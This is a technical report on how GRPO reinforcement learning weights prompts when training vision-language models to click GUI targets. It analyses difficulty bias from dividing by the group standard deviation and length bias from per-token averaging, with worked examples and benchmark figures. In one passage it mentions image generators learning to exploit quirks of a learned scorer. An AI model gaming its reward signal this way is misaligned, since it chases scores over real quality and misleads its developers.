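# Difficulty bias in group-relative policy optimization for visual grounding

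## How a model is trained to click by comparing its own attempts

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for language models. The model answers the same question several times, a rule or a second model scores the answers, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Since 2025 many developers have used GRPO for models that operate computers, mainly to teach them graphical user interface (GUI) grounding, which means finding the point or box on a screenshot that matches a written instruction. Difficulty bias arises because GRPO divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of scores in its group. That spread differs from question to question, so some questions change the model more than others. In GUI grounding the hard questions often involve small targets, so the bias affects how well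 a model learns to click something like a tiny toolbar icon.

### Grounding as a text answer

Early computer-operating agents mostly read the code behind a page. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SeeClick*, argued for using only the screenshot, because desktop and iOS programs often expose no such code, and where it exists it is long and leaves out layout and icons. They found that grounding was the main obstacle and treated it as ordinary text generation. The model receives a screenshot and a description and writes something like "click (0.49, 0.40)", where the numbers are fractions of the image's width and height. It writes these numbers as ordinary digits, whereas some earlier systems added a thousand special coordinate tokens to the vocabulary.

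Suppose a model is given a 3840×2160-pixel screenshot and the instruction "turn on snap to grid". The matching toolbar icon is 32 pixels square, about 0.012% of the image, and its centre is 1,536 pixels from the left edge and 108 from the top. If the model writes coordinates as fractions of the screen's width and height, to two decimals, only (0.40, 0.05) hits the icon. A horizontal step of 0.01 is 38 pixels, more than the icon's width, so if the icon were 19 pixels further right, no two-decimal answer would hit it. Newer models write finer coordinates. In *WinDOM* (2026), a training recipe for small grounding models, the model writes integers from 0 to 1000 on each axis. The icon's centre is then (400, 50), and 135 of roughly a million possible answers hit the icon. A click at (405, 50) misses, though it is off by only half a percent of the screen's width.

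Training on these answers requires a score, usually the hit reward. *UI-R1* (Lu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as 1 if the predicted point lies inside the target's box and 0 otherwise. When a model answers with a box, as in *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the centre of that box counts as the click. Benchmarks apply the same rule, so the hit reward trains a model on the same measure used to test it.

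The hit reward also discards information about how far a click missed. Cheng and colleagues measured the distance between their model's clicks and the targets and found that most of the wrong clicks landed close by. They concluded that the model often recognised the element but lacked precision. The hit reward gives these near misses the same zero as a click in the opposite corner of the screen. A graded reward, which varies continuously with distance to the target or overlap with it, would distinguish them. It also changes the arithmetic of GRPO in ways that matter later in this report.

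### One GRPO step

Each training prompt is a screenshot with an instruction. Suppose the model answers the snap-to-grid prompt eight times. Sampling is random, so the answers differ. Each answer is a rollout, and the eight rollouts form a group of size $G = 8$. If two rollouts hit the icon, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25.

Subtracting the mean reward leaves +0.75 for each hit and −0.25 for each miss. The mean estimates how well the model already does on this prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method GRPO is based on, trains a second network to make this estimate, which GRPO avoids by using the mean.

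The next step is to divide by the group standard deviation $\sigma$, the spread of the eight rewards. With $k$ hits among $G$ rollouts and a hit reward, $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is 0.433 here. The result is the advantage, which sets how strongly training makes a rollout more or less likely. It is +1.73 for each hit and −0.58 for each miss. The advantages sum to zero across the group.

Every token (a short piece of text, here often a digit or a bracket) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The training program averages over the tokens within each rollout, then over the rollouts, and slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the two hits more probable and those of the six misses less probable. It then samples new rollouts for other prompts and repeats the process.

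*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, writes the quantity to maximise as follows, with the ratio of probabilities abbreviated here to $\rho$ and the contribution of the $i$-th rollout to $J_i$:

$$
\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+J_2+\cdots+J_G}{G}\right]
$$

$$
J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}
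$$

$$
\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\sigma}
$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $q$ and the groups sampled for them. $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training, and $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the copy that produced the rollouts. The $i$-th rollout is $o_i$, its length in tokens is $|o_i|$, its $t$-th token is $o_{i,t}$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. The rollout's reward is $r_i$ and its advantage is $A_i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Clipping removes any further gain from raising this ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ when the advantage is positive, or from lowering it below $1-\varepsilon$ when the advantage is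 negative. The last term penalises drift from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the drift and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Clipping and the drift penalty matter less in this formula than they seem to. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of rollouts, when the old and new models are still identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. The drift penalty is optional. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) set $\beta$ to zero because the penalty is meant to keep the model where a learned scorer is reliable, and a fixed rule stays reliable however far the model drifts. This leaves the advantage and the factor $1/|o_i|$.

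Many recipes add other points to the hit reward. Lu and colleagues give one point for naming the right type of action and another for following the answer format. If all eight rollouts earn these points, the mean rises by the same amount, and subtracting it cancels them. A model that reliably earns both therefore effectively trains on hits and misses alone.

A group whose rewards are all equal is called a silent group, and it provides no training signal. The mean reward is zero if all eight attempts miss and one if all eight hit. In both cases every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Implementations add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, but the advantages remain zero. *VISTA* (2026), another training method for grounding, takes this problem as its starting point.

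### From mathematics to screens

GRPO was first used for school and competition mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each and scoring them with a learned reward model. The trained model solved 51.7% of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Training made the model's most frequent answer correct more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of many samples was right. *DeepSeekMath* tentatively concludes that GRPO made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. If the same holds for clicking, GRPO will make a model more reliable on targets it already hits occasionally, but do little for targets it never hits.

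DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in 2025, popularized the method with a simpler scorer, a rule that checks whether the final answer is correct. Such a rule suits clicking because it can check any number of attempts against a dataset's target boxes without further labeling.

In *UI-R1*, first posted in March 2025, Lu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on 136 examples and raised its accuracy on professional software screens from 11.8% to 17.8%. A month later, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *GUI-R1* with 3,000 examples and the same hit rule. They also compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the correct answers. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO reached 25.2% on those screens, compared with 13.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the same examples.

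Both teams filtered their training examples by difficulty before GRPO training began. Lu and colleagues kept only examples that the untrained model got wrong. Luo and colleagues had a model answer each candidate ten times and discarded those it always missed or always hit. Lu's data set therefore deliberately includes targets that may be too hard for the model, which Luo's excludes.

Zhou and colleagues then narrowed the problem to grounding alone. Existing agents differed in base model, data and training schedule, which made it hard to tell what reinforcement learning contributed. They found that accuracy fell as models wrote longer chains of reasoning before clicking, and they trained their own model to answer directly. By May 2026, *GUI-C$^2$* (2026), a grounding method that weights its training by difficulty, described reinforcement learning as the mainstream approach to the task.

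### Two tests, one with much smaller targets

Most of the evidence on grounding comes from two benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues built the first, ScreenSpot, from everyday phone, desktop and web screens. *Iris* (2024), a later grounding system, gives the exact counts. *OS-ATLAS* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) corrected ScreenSpot's misspelt instructions and wrong boxes and released the result as ScreenSpot-v2, with the same number of questions. The second benchmark, *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), covers professional programs such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB. People with at least five years' experience of each program captured their own screens as they worked, with display scaling switched off. The resolutions below come from *FocusUI* (2026), a method for processing large screenshots with less computation.

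| | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,272 (502 mobile, 334 desktop, 436 web) | 1,581 |
| Screenshots | 610 | 1,581 |
| Average resolution | 1725×1657 (v2) | 3267×1727 |
| Largest resolution | 2880×1800 (v2) | 6016×3384 |
| Average target, share of the image | 2.01% | 0.07% |

The last row matters most here. On the example's 3840×2160 screen, 2.01% is a square about 408 pixels on a side, and 0.07% is a square of about 76. Li and colleagues point out that part of the gap arises because ScreenSpot contains crops of larger screens, which inflates each target's share of the image. The average also overstates the size of a typical ScreenSpot-Pro target. *ST-Lite* (2026), a paper on memory use in screen agents, reports a median of 0.04%, and a quarter of the targets cover 0.01% or less, about the size of the snap-to-grid icon.

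Both benchmarks separate text targets from icons. ScreenSpot has plenty of each on every platform. In ScreenSpot-Pro, an element counts as an icon only if it has no text, so a labelled toolbar button counts as text. The ScreenSpot-Pro paper gives the share of text targets as 62.6%, but its table of applications totals 977 text targets and 604 icons, which makes the share 61.8%.

Li and colleagues sorted ScreenSpot-v2 targets by relative size and found that all four models they plotted were less accurate on smaller ones. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the best model of early 2025, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 28.1% of text targets and 4.0% of icons, or 18.9% overall. Scores have risen a great deal since then, and several models in the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) exceed 90% on ScreenSpot-v2. However, *V2P* (2025), which presents a method for more precise localisation, attributes part of the high scores on that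 benchmark to large elements, which an imprecise click can still hit.

Training accounts for only part of the difficulty of small targets. Li and colleagues also let OS-Atlas-7B click once, cropped a 1024×1024-pixel window around that click, and asked it again. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 40.2% without any change to the model. So for at least a fifth of the items, the first click missed but landed close enough for the crop to contain the target, and a hit reward gives such clicks nothing.

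### Who gets the training effort

All prompts update the same weights, and a training run has a limited number of updates. The GRPO formula divides by $\sigma$, which differs between prompts, and by $|o_i|$, which differs between rollouts. These divisions help determine how much each prompt influences training, and so whether small targets get their share. Liu and colleagues, studying mathematical training, named the resulting distortions difficulty bias and length bias, respectively, and both terms are still in use. Their variant of the method, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions.

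Liu and colleagues write that dividing by $\sigma$ gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. Zhou and colleagues, who applied this diagnosis to grounding, conclude instead that the GRPO objective favours easy examples and under-trains hard ones, and they add a weight for small targets to compensate. For hit rewards, the formula for $\sigma$ is short enough to check these claims by hand.

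## Calculating how much each prompt moves the model

Training changes all of a model's weights at once, so a prompt's influence is a list of small changes, one for each weight. GRPO builds that list from score vectors. A rollout's score vector gives, for every weight, how fast the log-probability of its answer rises as the weight increases. For the snap-to-grid prompt, a small step along the score vector of the answer (400, 50) makes that answer more probable, and a small step in the opposite direction makes it less probable. GRPO multiplies each rollout's score vector by its advantage and averages the results over the group.

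### The update with hit rewards

With a hit reward, all the hits in a group share one advantage and all the misses share another. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts hit, the mean reward is $k/G$, so each hit has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each miss has $-k/(G\sigma)$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the mean score vector of the hits and $\bar s_-$ that of the misses. The group's update $g$ is then

$$
g=\frac{1}{G}\left[k\cdot\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,\bar s_+-(G-k)\cdot\frac{k}{G\sigma}\,\bar s_-\right]=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)
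$$

Because $\sigma^2=k(G-k)/G^2$, the fraction on the right equals $\sigma$. The mean-only advantage, which Dr. GRPO uses, has no $\sigma$ in the denominator, so its fraction equals $\sigma^2$:

$$
g_{\text{GRPO}}=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad g_{\text{mean-only}}=\sigma^2\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)
$$

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the GRPO identity for any group size and any number of weights in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The contrast between hits and misses, $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$, sets the direction of the update, towards the answers that hit and away from those that missed, and the factor in front scales the update. Without dividing by $\sigma$, the update therefore scales with $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$.

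The table below covers groups of eight. Its last two columns give the size of the update relative to an evenly split group with the same contrast.

| Hits out of 8 | σ | GRPO advantage (hit / miss) | Mean-only advantage (hit / miss) | GRPO update | Mean-only update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
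| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The single hit in the first row has by far the largest advantage, but it is only one rollout. The four hits in the evenly split group have an advantage of 1 each, for a total of 4. A rare hit can therefore have a large advantage even when the update for the whole group is small. The snap-to-grid group, with two hits, falls in between, at 0.87 under GRPO and 0.75 under the mean-only advantage.

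Dropping the division also makes every advantage smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when a group has a single success, the advantages shrink by a factor of about three in groups of eight and by up to ten in groups of 64 to 128. Much of this shrinkage is common to all prompts and has little effect, because popular optimizers such as AdamW are largely insensitive to the overall size of a gradient (Wei, Pu and colleagues, *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, 2026). They do not remove the differences in weight between prompts in a batch, so the last two columns of the table matter more than the raw advantages. The shrinkage does affect the balance between the reward and the drift penalty, because the penalty is not part of the advantage. If $\beta$ stays the same, dropping the division makes the penalty two to three times stronger relative to the reward in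 groups of eight.

Some programs also calculate $\sigma$ differently, dividing the sum of squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$. *SPPO* (2026) starts its derivation from the version that divides by $G$. For one hit in eight, dividing by $G-1$ changes the advantages to +2.47 for the hit and −0.35 for each miss. This scales the advantages in every group of eight by the same factor, so the relative weights don't change.

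### Over-weighted compared with what?

Liu and colleagues define difficulty bias as extra weight on groups with a low $\sigma$, compared with the mean-only advantage. This is consistent with the table, even though these groups produce the smallest updates. GRPO multiplies the mean-only update by $1/\sigma$, which is 3.02 for one or seven hits and 2 for four hits, so the multiplier is 51% larger for the lopsided groups. The evenly split group still moves the model most under both methods, but its lead is smaller under GRPO.

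Normalization does not inherently cause this bias. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages over a whole batch. This divides every prompt's rewards by the same number, so the prompts' relative weights stay the same.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the term "difficulty bias" for the opposite complaint in *DisCO*, a training method for reasoning models. They object that GRPO's weight, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a success rate $p$, is too small for very easy and very hard questions, and they want the contrast between correct and incorrect answers to have the same weight for every question. They argue that if a model solves a question once in ten attempts, training should make full use of that success. *MCPO* (2026) adopts the same analysis and calls the result a severe misallocation.

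To test their argument, Li and colleagues removed the weight and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model soon had more questions that it always got right, and fewer that it always got wrong, than a model trained with ordinary GRPO. This supports giving very easy and very hard questions more weight than GRPO does, at least for mathematics.

By that standard, Dr. GRPO is worse than GRPO. Li and colleagues find that it still has a weight of $p(1-p)$, but write that this mitigates the imbalance. The weights do differ less in absolute terms, because they are all smaller, but the ratios between them are larger. A question with a 10% success rate gets 60% of the maximum weight under GRPO and only 36% under Dr. GRPO. The ratio is the better guide because common optimizers largely ignore the overall scale.

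With hit rewards, one hit and seven hits give the same $\sigma$, so the formula treats a hard prompt and an equally lopsided easy one alike. Zhou and colleagues claim that GRPO favours easy grounding examples over hard ones. They are right that a hard prompt moves the model less than a medium one with the same contrast, but dividing by $\sigma$ does not cause this. Dropping the division lowers the hard prompt's update relative to the medium one from 0.66 to 0.44.

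### The objective that GRPO climbs

Another way to compare the two methods is to ask what quantity each one increases on average. Let $\nabla p$ be the gradient of the success rate, that is, the direction in which a change to the weights raises $p$ fastest. The average score vector of a hit is $\nabla p/p$. This is because $p$ is the total probability of all answers that hit, and an answer's score vector is the gradient of its probability divided by the probability itself. All probabilities add up to one, so whatever the hits gain the misses lose, and the average score vector of a miss is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. The average contrast is the difference between the two:

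$$
\frac{\nabla p}{p}+\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}
$$

In a large group, $\sigma^2$ is close to $p(1-p)$. The mean-only update multiplies the contrast by $\sigma^2$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $\nabla p$, so it increases the success rate. GRPO multiplies the contrast by $\sigma$ instead, which leaves $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts rather than the average of $p$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) both derive this result.

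The new objective gives more weight to improvements on prompts whose success rate $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Raising $p$ from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10. Going from 90% to 95% also adds 0.19, so improvements on nearly solved prompts count as much as improvements on prompts the model almost always fails. Each of these gains would add 0.05 if the objective were the plain success rate.

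A hard prompt can have a higher weight and still move the model less. GRPO multiplies $\nabla p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which grows as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. But for prompts with the same contrast, $\nabla p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which shrinks faster than the weight grows.

Davis and Recht add a third option, dividing by the variance $\sigma^2$. In large groups this comes close to maximizing the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It also gives every prompt's contrast the same weight, as in the variant that Li and colleagues tested in *DisCO*. The three choices form a series:

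| Reward minus mean, divided by | Factor on the contrast | Quantity that training increases | Weight of a small gain at p = 0.1, relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (mean-only) | p(1−p) | p | 1 |
| σ (GRPO) | √(p(1−p)) | 2 arcsin √p | 1.67 |
| σ² | 1 | ln(p/(1−p)) | 2.78 |

Statisticians have long used the arcsine transformation to even out sampling noise. An observed success rate is noisier near 50% than near 0% or 100%, but after the transformation the noise is about the same everywhere. In the geometric picture from *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026), the point $(\sqrt{p},\sqrt{1-p})$ moves along a quarter circle as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. In large groups, GRPO gives equal weight to equal distances along that arc.

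Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any of the other transformations, to $p$ itself. They compare this to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task. All of the transformations increase with $p$, so a model that can solve every prompt would reach the same optimum under each. The choice matters when a model cannot solve every prompt or when training stops early, because it then affects which prompts improve first.

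Davis and Recht also show that the small constant that implementations add to $\sigma$ can shift GRPO between the two objectives, with larger constants bringing it closer to the plain success rate. With a constant of 1, for example, the division would favour a group with one hit in eight over an evenly split group by 13%, instead of 51% without the constant. The tiny constants used only to prevent division by zero have almost no effect on hit rewards.

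### What changes in small groups

The arcsine result applies to very large groups, but training often uses groups of eight or sixteen rollouts. With the mean-only advantage, the mean subtracted from each rollout's reward includes that reward, which shrinks the average update to $(G-1)/G$ times $\nabla p$. This factor is the same for every prompt, so the average update still follows the gradient of the plain success rate.

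GRPO loses more of the large-group update on extreme prompts. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight achieves 93% of that update when $p$ is 0.5, but only 54% when $p$ is 0.05, where two-thirds of groups contain no hit and so provide no signal. Reaching 95% takes 11 rollouts at $p=0.5$ and 69 at $p=0.05$.

Difficulty bias is much milder at ordinary group sizes than the arcsine formula suggests. In the large-group limit, a small gain at $p=0.05$ has 2.3 times the weight of the same gain at $p=0.5$, but with eight rollouts the ratio is only 1.33. The large-group weight also grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero, whereas the weight in a group of $G$ rollouts never exceeds $\sqrt{G-1}$, a limit that follows from a bound in Okonkwo et al. With eight rollouts, no prompt can therefore have more than 1.43 times the weight of one with $p=0.5$.

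Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of dividing by $\sigma$ on a real distribution of difficulty, using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. In the large-group limit, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total update under the mean-only advantage and 24.7% under GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The simulated model had one adjustable number per problem, which gives every problem the same contrast, so these figures isolate the effect of $\sigma$ and do not predict the effect in a real network. They suggest that with hit rewards and small groups, the division shifts a few percent of the total update.

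### Graded rewards have no such ceiling

With hit rewards, a nonzero $\sigma$ cannot be tiny, which limits the effect of dividing by it. In a group of eight rollouts, the smallest nonzero $\sigma$ is 0.331 and the largest is 0.5. With sixteen rollouts, the smallest nonzero value is 0.242, so dividing by $\sigma$ can weight one group at most about twice as heavily as another.

A graded reward can take any value, so the derivation with two shared advantages no longer applies. The mean-only update becomes the covariance between the rewards and the score vectors, and GRPO divides that covariance by $\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ no longer depends on the success rate alone, and it can be arbitrarily small. Wei and colleagues note that with continuous rewards, the standard deviations of different groups can differ by orders of magnitude, and dividing by them can give too much weight to uninformative groups,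 so they used Dr. GRPO for the main results of their simulated control tasks.

Suppose a model clicks four times on a large panel, and a graded reward gives the clicks 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 according to their distance from the centre. All four clicks would work. The mean is 0.915 and $\sigma$ is 0.0112, so GRPO's advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the model also clicks four times on a small icon, with a hit reward, and hits it twice, the advantages are +1 for each hit and −1 for each miss. The mean square of the advantages is 1 in each group, so their typical size is the same for both prompts.

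| | Rewards | σ | GRPO advantages | Mean-only advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large panel | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 | 0.0112 | ±1.34, ±0.45 | ±0.015, ±0.005 |
| Small icon | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | ±1 | ±0.5 |

GRPO gives the panel and the icon equal weight, even though the differences between responses are trivial for the panel, but for the icon they decide whether the click succeeds. When the advantage subtracts only the mean, the icon's advantages are about 45 times larger than the panel's in root mean square. In this example, removing the division by the standard deviation shifts weight toward the small target, whereas with hit rewards it shifts weight away from hard prompts.

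This happens because dividing by $\sigma$ erases the scale of the rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gaps in the first group are ten times wider, but both groups end up with advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards. Rewards of 0.93 and 0.92 therefore produce the same advantages as a hit and a miss.

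For the same reason, giving a graded reward a small coefficient is not a reliable safeguard. If a recipe adds 0.01 times a closeness score to the hit reward, the extra term hardly matters when a group contains both hits and misses. But when all eight clicks hit a large panel, only the extra term varies, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies it to the size of an ordinary advantage. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in language-model agents that received an extra reward at every step. Over a tenfold range of coefficients, the magnified advantages stayed at roughly ±7 to ±9, and performance collapsed every time. These values exceed 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight, because the software compared up to 200 individual steps with one another.

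Work on other tasks has found similar problems. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the term "illusory advantage" for cases in which a learned scorer gives similar images nearly equal scores and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the gaps. The generator then learns to exploit quirks of the scorer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as true quality plus noise, and concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable but hurts when they are noisy and close together.

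That explanation only partly applies to grounding. The distance between a click and a labelled box is exact, so it lacks the random error of a learned scorer. The problem with the panel is instead that its differences are irrelevant, since moving a click closer to the centre of a large button does not make it work any better.

Small differences can also be informative. Suppose four clicks all miss a tiny icon and receive graded rewards of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 for closeness. GRPO again turns these into advantages of ±1.34 and ±0.45, and the model learns which click came nearest. The mean-only advantage would be at most ±0.015, so the prompt would barely change the model. Whether dividing by the standard deviation helps small targets under a graded reward therefore depends on how much the reward varies between near and distant misses, compared with how much it varies between equally good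 clicks on large targets.

### Limits of the calculation

The identities with $\sigma$ and $\sigma^2$ are exact only for the first update after sampling, before clipping has any effect. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that they are only a proxy if training reuses the rollouts for further updates. They also leave out the drift penalty.

A more important limitation is that the relative updates of 0.66 and 0.44 assume the contrast is equally long in every group, when its length can vary. Suppose instead that all eight score vectors have the same length but are perpendicular to each other. The contrast is then longer in an uneven group, where one of the two means consists of a single rollout. The extra length exactly offsets $\sigma$, so GRPO's update is as large for one hit as for four, while the mean-only update for one hit is 0.66 times as large as for four. In both scenarios, the division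 raises the one-hit group by 51% relative to the even split. This increase is the same for any contrast, because both methods use the same contrast for a given group.

In grounding, the contrast depends partly on where the misses land. The answers (400, 50) and (405, 50) start with the same digits, and the contributions of these shared tokens cancel when training subtracts one score vector from the other. An answer on the far side of the screen already differs at the first digit, so less cancels. Two prompts with the same number of hits can therefore move the model by different amounts. GRPO's factor $1/|o_i|$ also changes the contrast by shortening the score vectors of long rollouts, but it doesn't change the $\sigma$ in front of the contrast.

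## Checking whether response length distorts the update

The factor $1/|o_i|$ averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout, so each token has less weight in a longer rollout. Suppose the model writes reasoning before it clicks, and two of the six misses in the snap-to-grid group are 40 and 120 tokens long. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but each token receives about −0.0144 in the shorter miss and −0.0048, a third of the penalty, in the longer one. Similarly, at an advantage of +1.73, each token receives about +0.043 in a 40-token hit and +0.014 in a 120-token hit.

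A rollout's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so on the first update GRPO in effect divides each rollout's advantage by its length. A 40-token rollout therefore gets three times the weight of a 120-token rollout with the same advantage, whether it is a hit or a miss. Liu and colleagues conclude that training favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. They also found this division in five open-source PPO implementations, although the PPO formula does not contain it. Changing the algorithm therefore may not remove length bias, and a developer has to read the loss function in the code.

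The effect of the bias depends on what the extra tokens are. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to find many objects in crowded images, where a shorter answer lists fewer objects. Early in training, the shorter answers were more likely to have positive advantages, so the length divisor pushed the model towards reporting fewer objects. In grounding, by contrast, most of the extra tokens are reasoning.

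### Longer wrong answers in training

Zhou and colleagues observed the predicted pattern in grounding, with wrong responses growing longer during training and correct ones growing shorter. They consider this especially harmful because longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. When they tested InfiGUI-R1-3B, a model that reasons before it clicks, on ScreenSpot, accuracy fell as the number of output tokens rose, particularly for text targets. Accuracy rose with the number of image tokens, the pieces into which the model divides a screenshot. Among items with similar numbers of image tokens, those with a larger share of text tokens had lower accuracy.

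These are correlations, and a confusing screenshot could cause both long reasoning and a missed target. The training pattern also has more than one possible cause. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong answers were systematically longer than correct ones in mathematical training, but did not attribute the gap to the length divisor. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a large gap in the same direction for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's per-response averaging. A gap that widens during training is better evidence of length bias than a gap measured at one point, but it is still not conclusive.

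Liu and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter. But Dr. GRPO removes both the length divisor and the division by $\sigma$, so the comparison does not show how much of the change came from removing the length divisor.

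*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same mechanism but calls its impact on GRPO "not very significant", because the contributions of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance within a step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token.

### Is length bias a kind of difficulty bias?

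Zhou and colleagues argue that response length does distort the update. They say that dividing by length leads the model towards longer wrong responses, which are harder to learn from, and that this indirectly shifts training towards easier examples. The effect should be strongest on hard prompts because they produce more wrong responses.

The formula from the previous section supports only part of this. If every hit in a group has $L_+$ tokens and every miss has $L_-$, the update becomes

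$$
g=\sigma\left(\frac{\bar s_+}{L_+}-\frac{\bar s_-}{L_-}\right)
$$

The number of misses affects the update only through $\sigma$, as before. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, more misses do not add to the length bias. Long misses weaken the push away from misses, but not the push towards hits.

Length bias becomes a difficulty bias if hard prompts draw longer responses overall. Suppose every response to an easy prompt has 40 tokens and every response to a hard one has 120. Dividing by length instead of by a constant then cuts the hard prompt's weight relative to the easy prompt's to a third. This can outweigh the effect of dividing by $\sigma$, which gives a group of eight with one hit 51% more weight than an evenly split group. If the one-hit group's responses are more than about 1.5 times as long as the evenly split group's, GRPO's two divisions together lower its relative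 weight. At three times the length, they halve it.

So Zhou and colleagues could be right that GRPO favours easy examples, but only because of the length divisor, and only for a model whose responses are much longer on hard prompts. Their own figures show little sign of that. InfiGUI-R1-3B averaged 107 tokens on ScreenSpot's mobile items, 107 on desktop and 114 on web. However, averages over whole platforms can hide larger differences between prompts, which are what matter here.

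The rest of their argument is that, over many updates, a model that drifts towards long wrong answers will also fail more often, so some prompts will become harder than they were. This requires longer reasoning itself to cause misses, which the correlation on ScreenSpot cannot establish.

### When the bias is large enough to matter

A model that outputs only coordinates has almost no length bias, so there is little reason to change the divisor for it. GUI-G1-3B, which Zhou and colleagues trained to answer directly, writes a box in a fixed format and averaged 37 tokens on mobile and 39 on desktop and web. If the answers in a group ranged from 36 to 40 tokens, the per-token weights would differ by up to 11%. The length varies mostly with the number of digits in the coordinates. On a 0–1000 scale, for example, a click at height 105 takes one more digit than a click at height 50.

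If the model reasons before answering, response lengths need to be measured, because a group whose responses run from 60 to 180 tokens has a threefold difference in per-token weight. Two comparisons from the training log are enough to start with, and both should exclude silent groups. Comparing the average length of hits and misses within the same group shows the bias between answers to one prompt. Comparing average length across prompts with different success rates or target sizes shows whether long responses reduce the weight of hard prompts.

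### What each divisor changes

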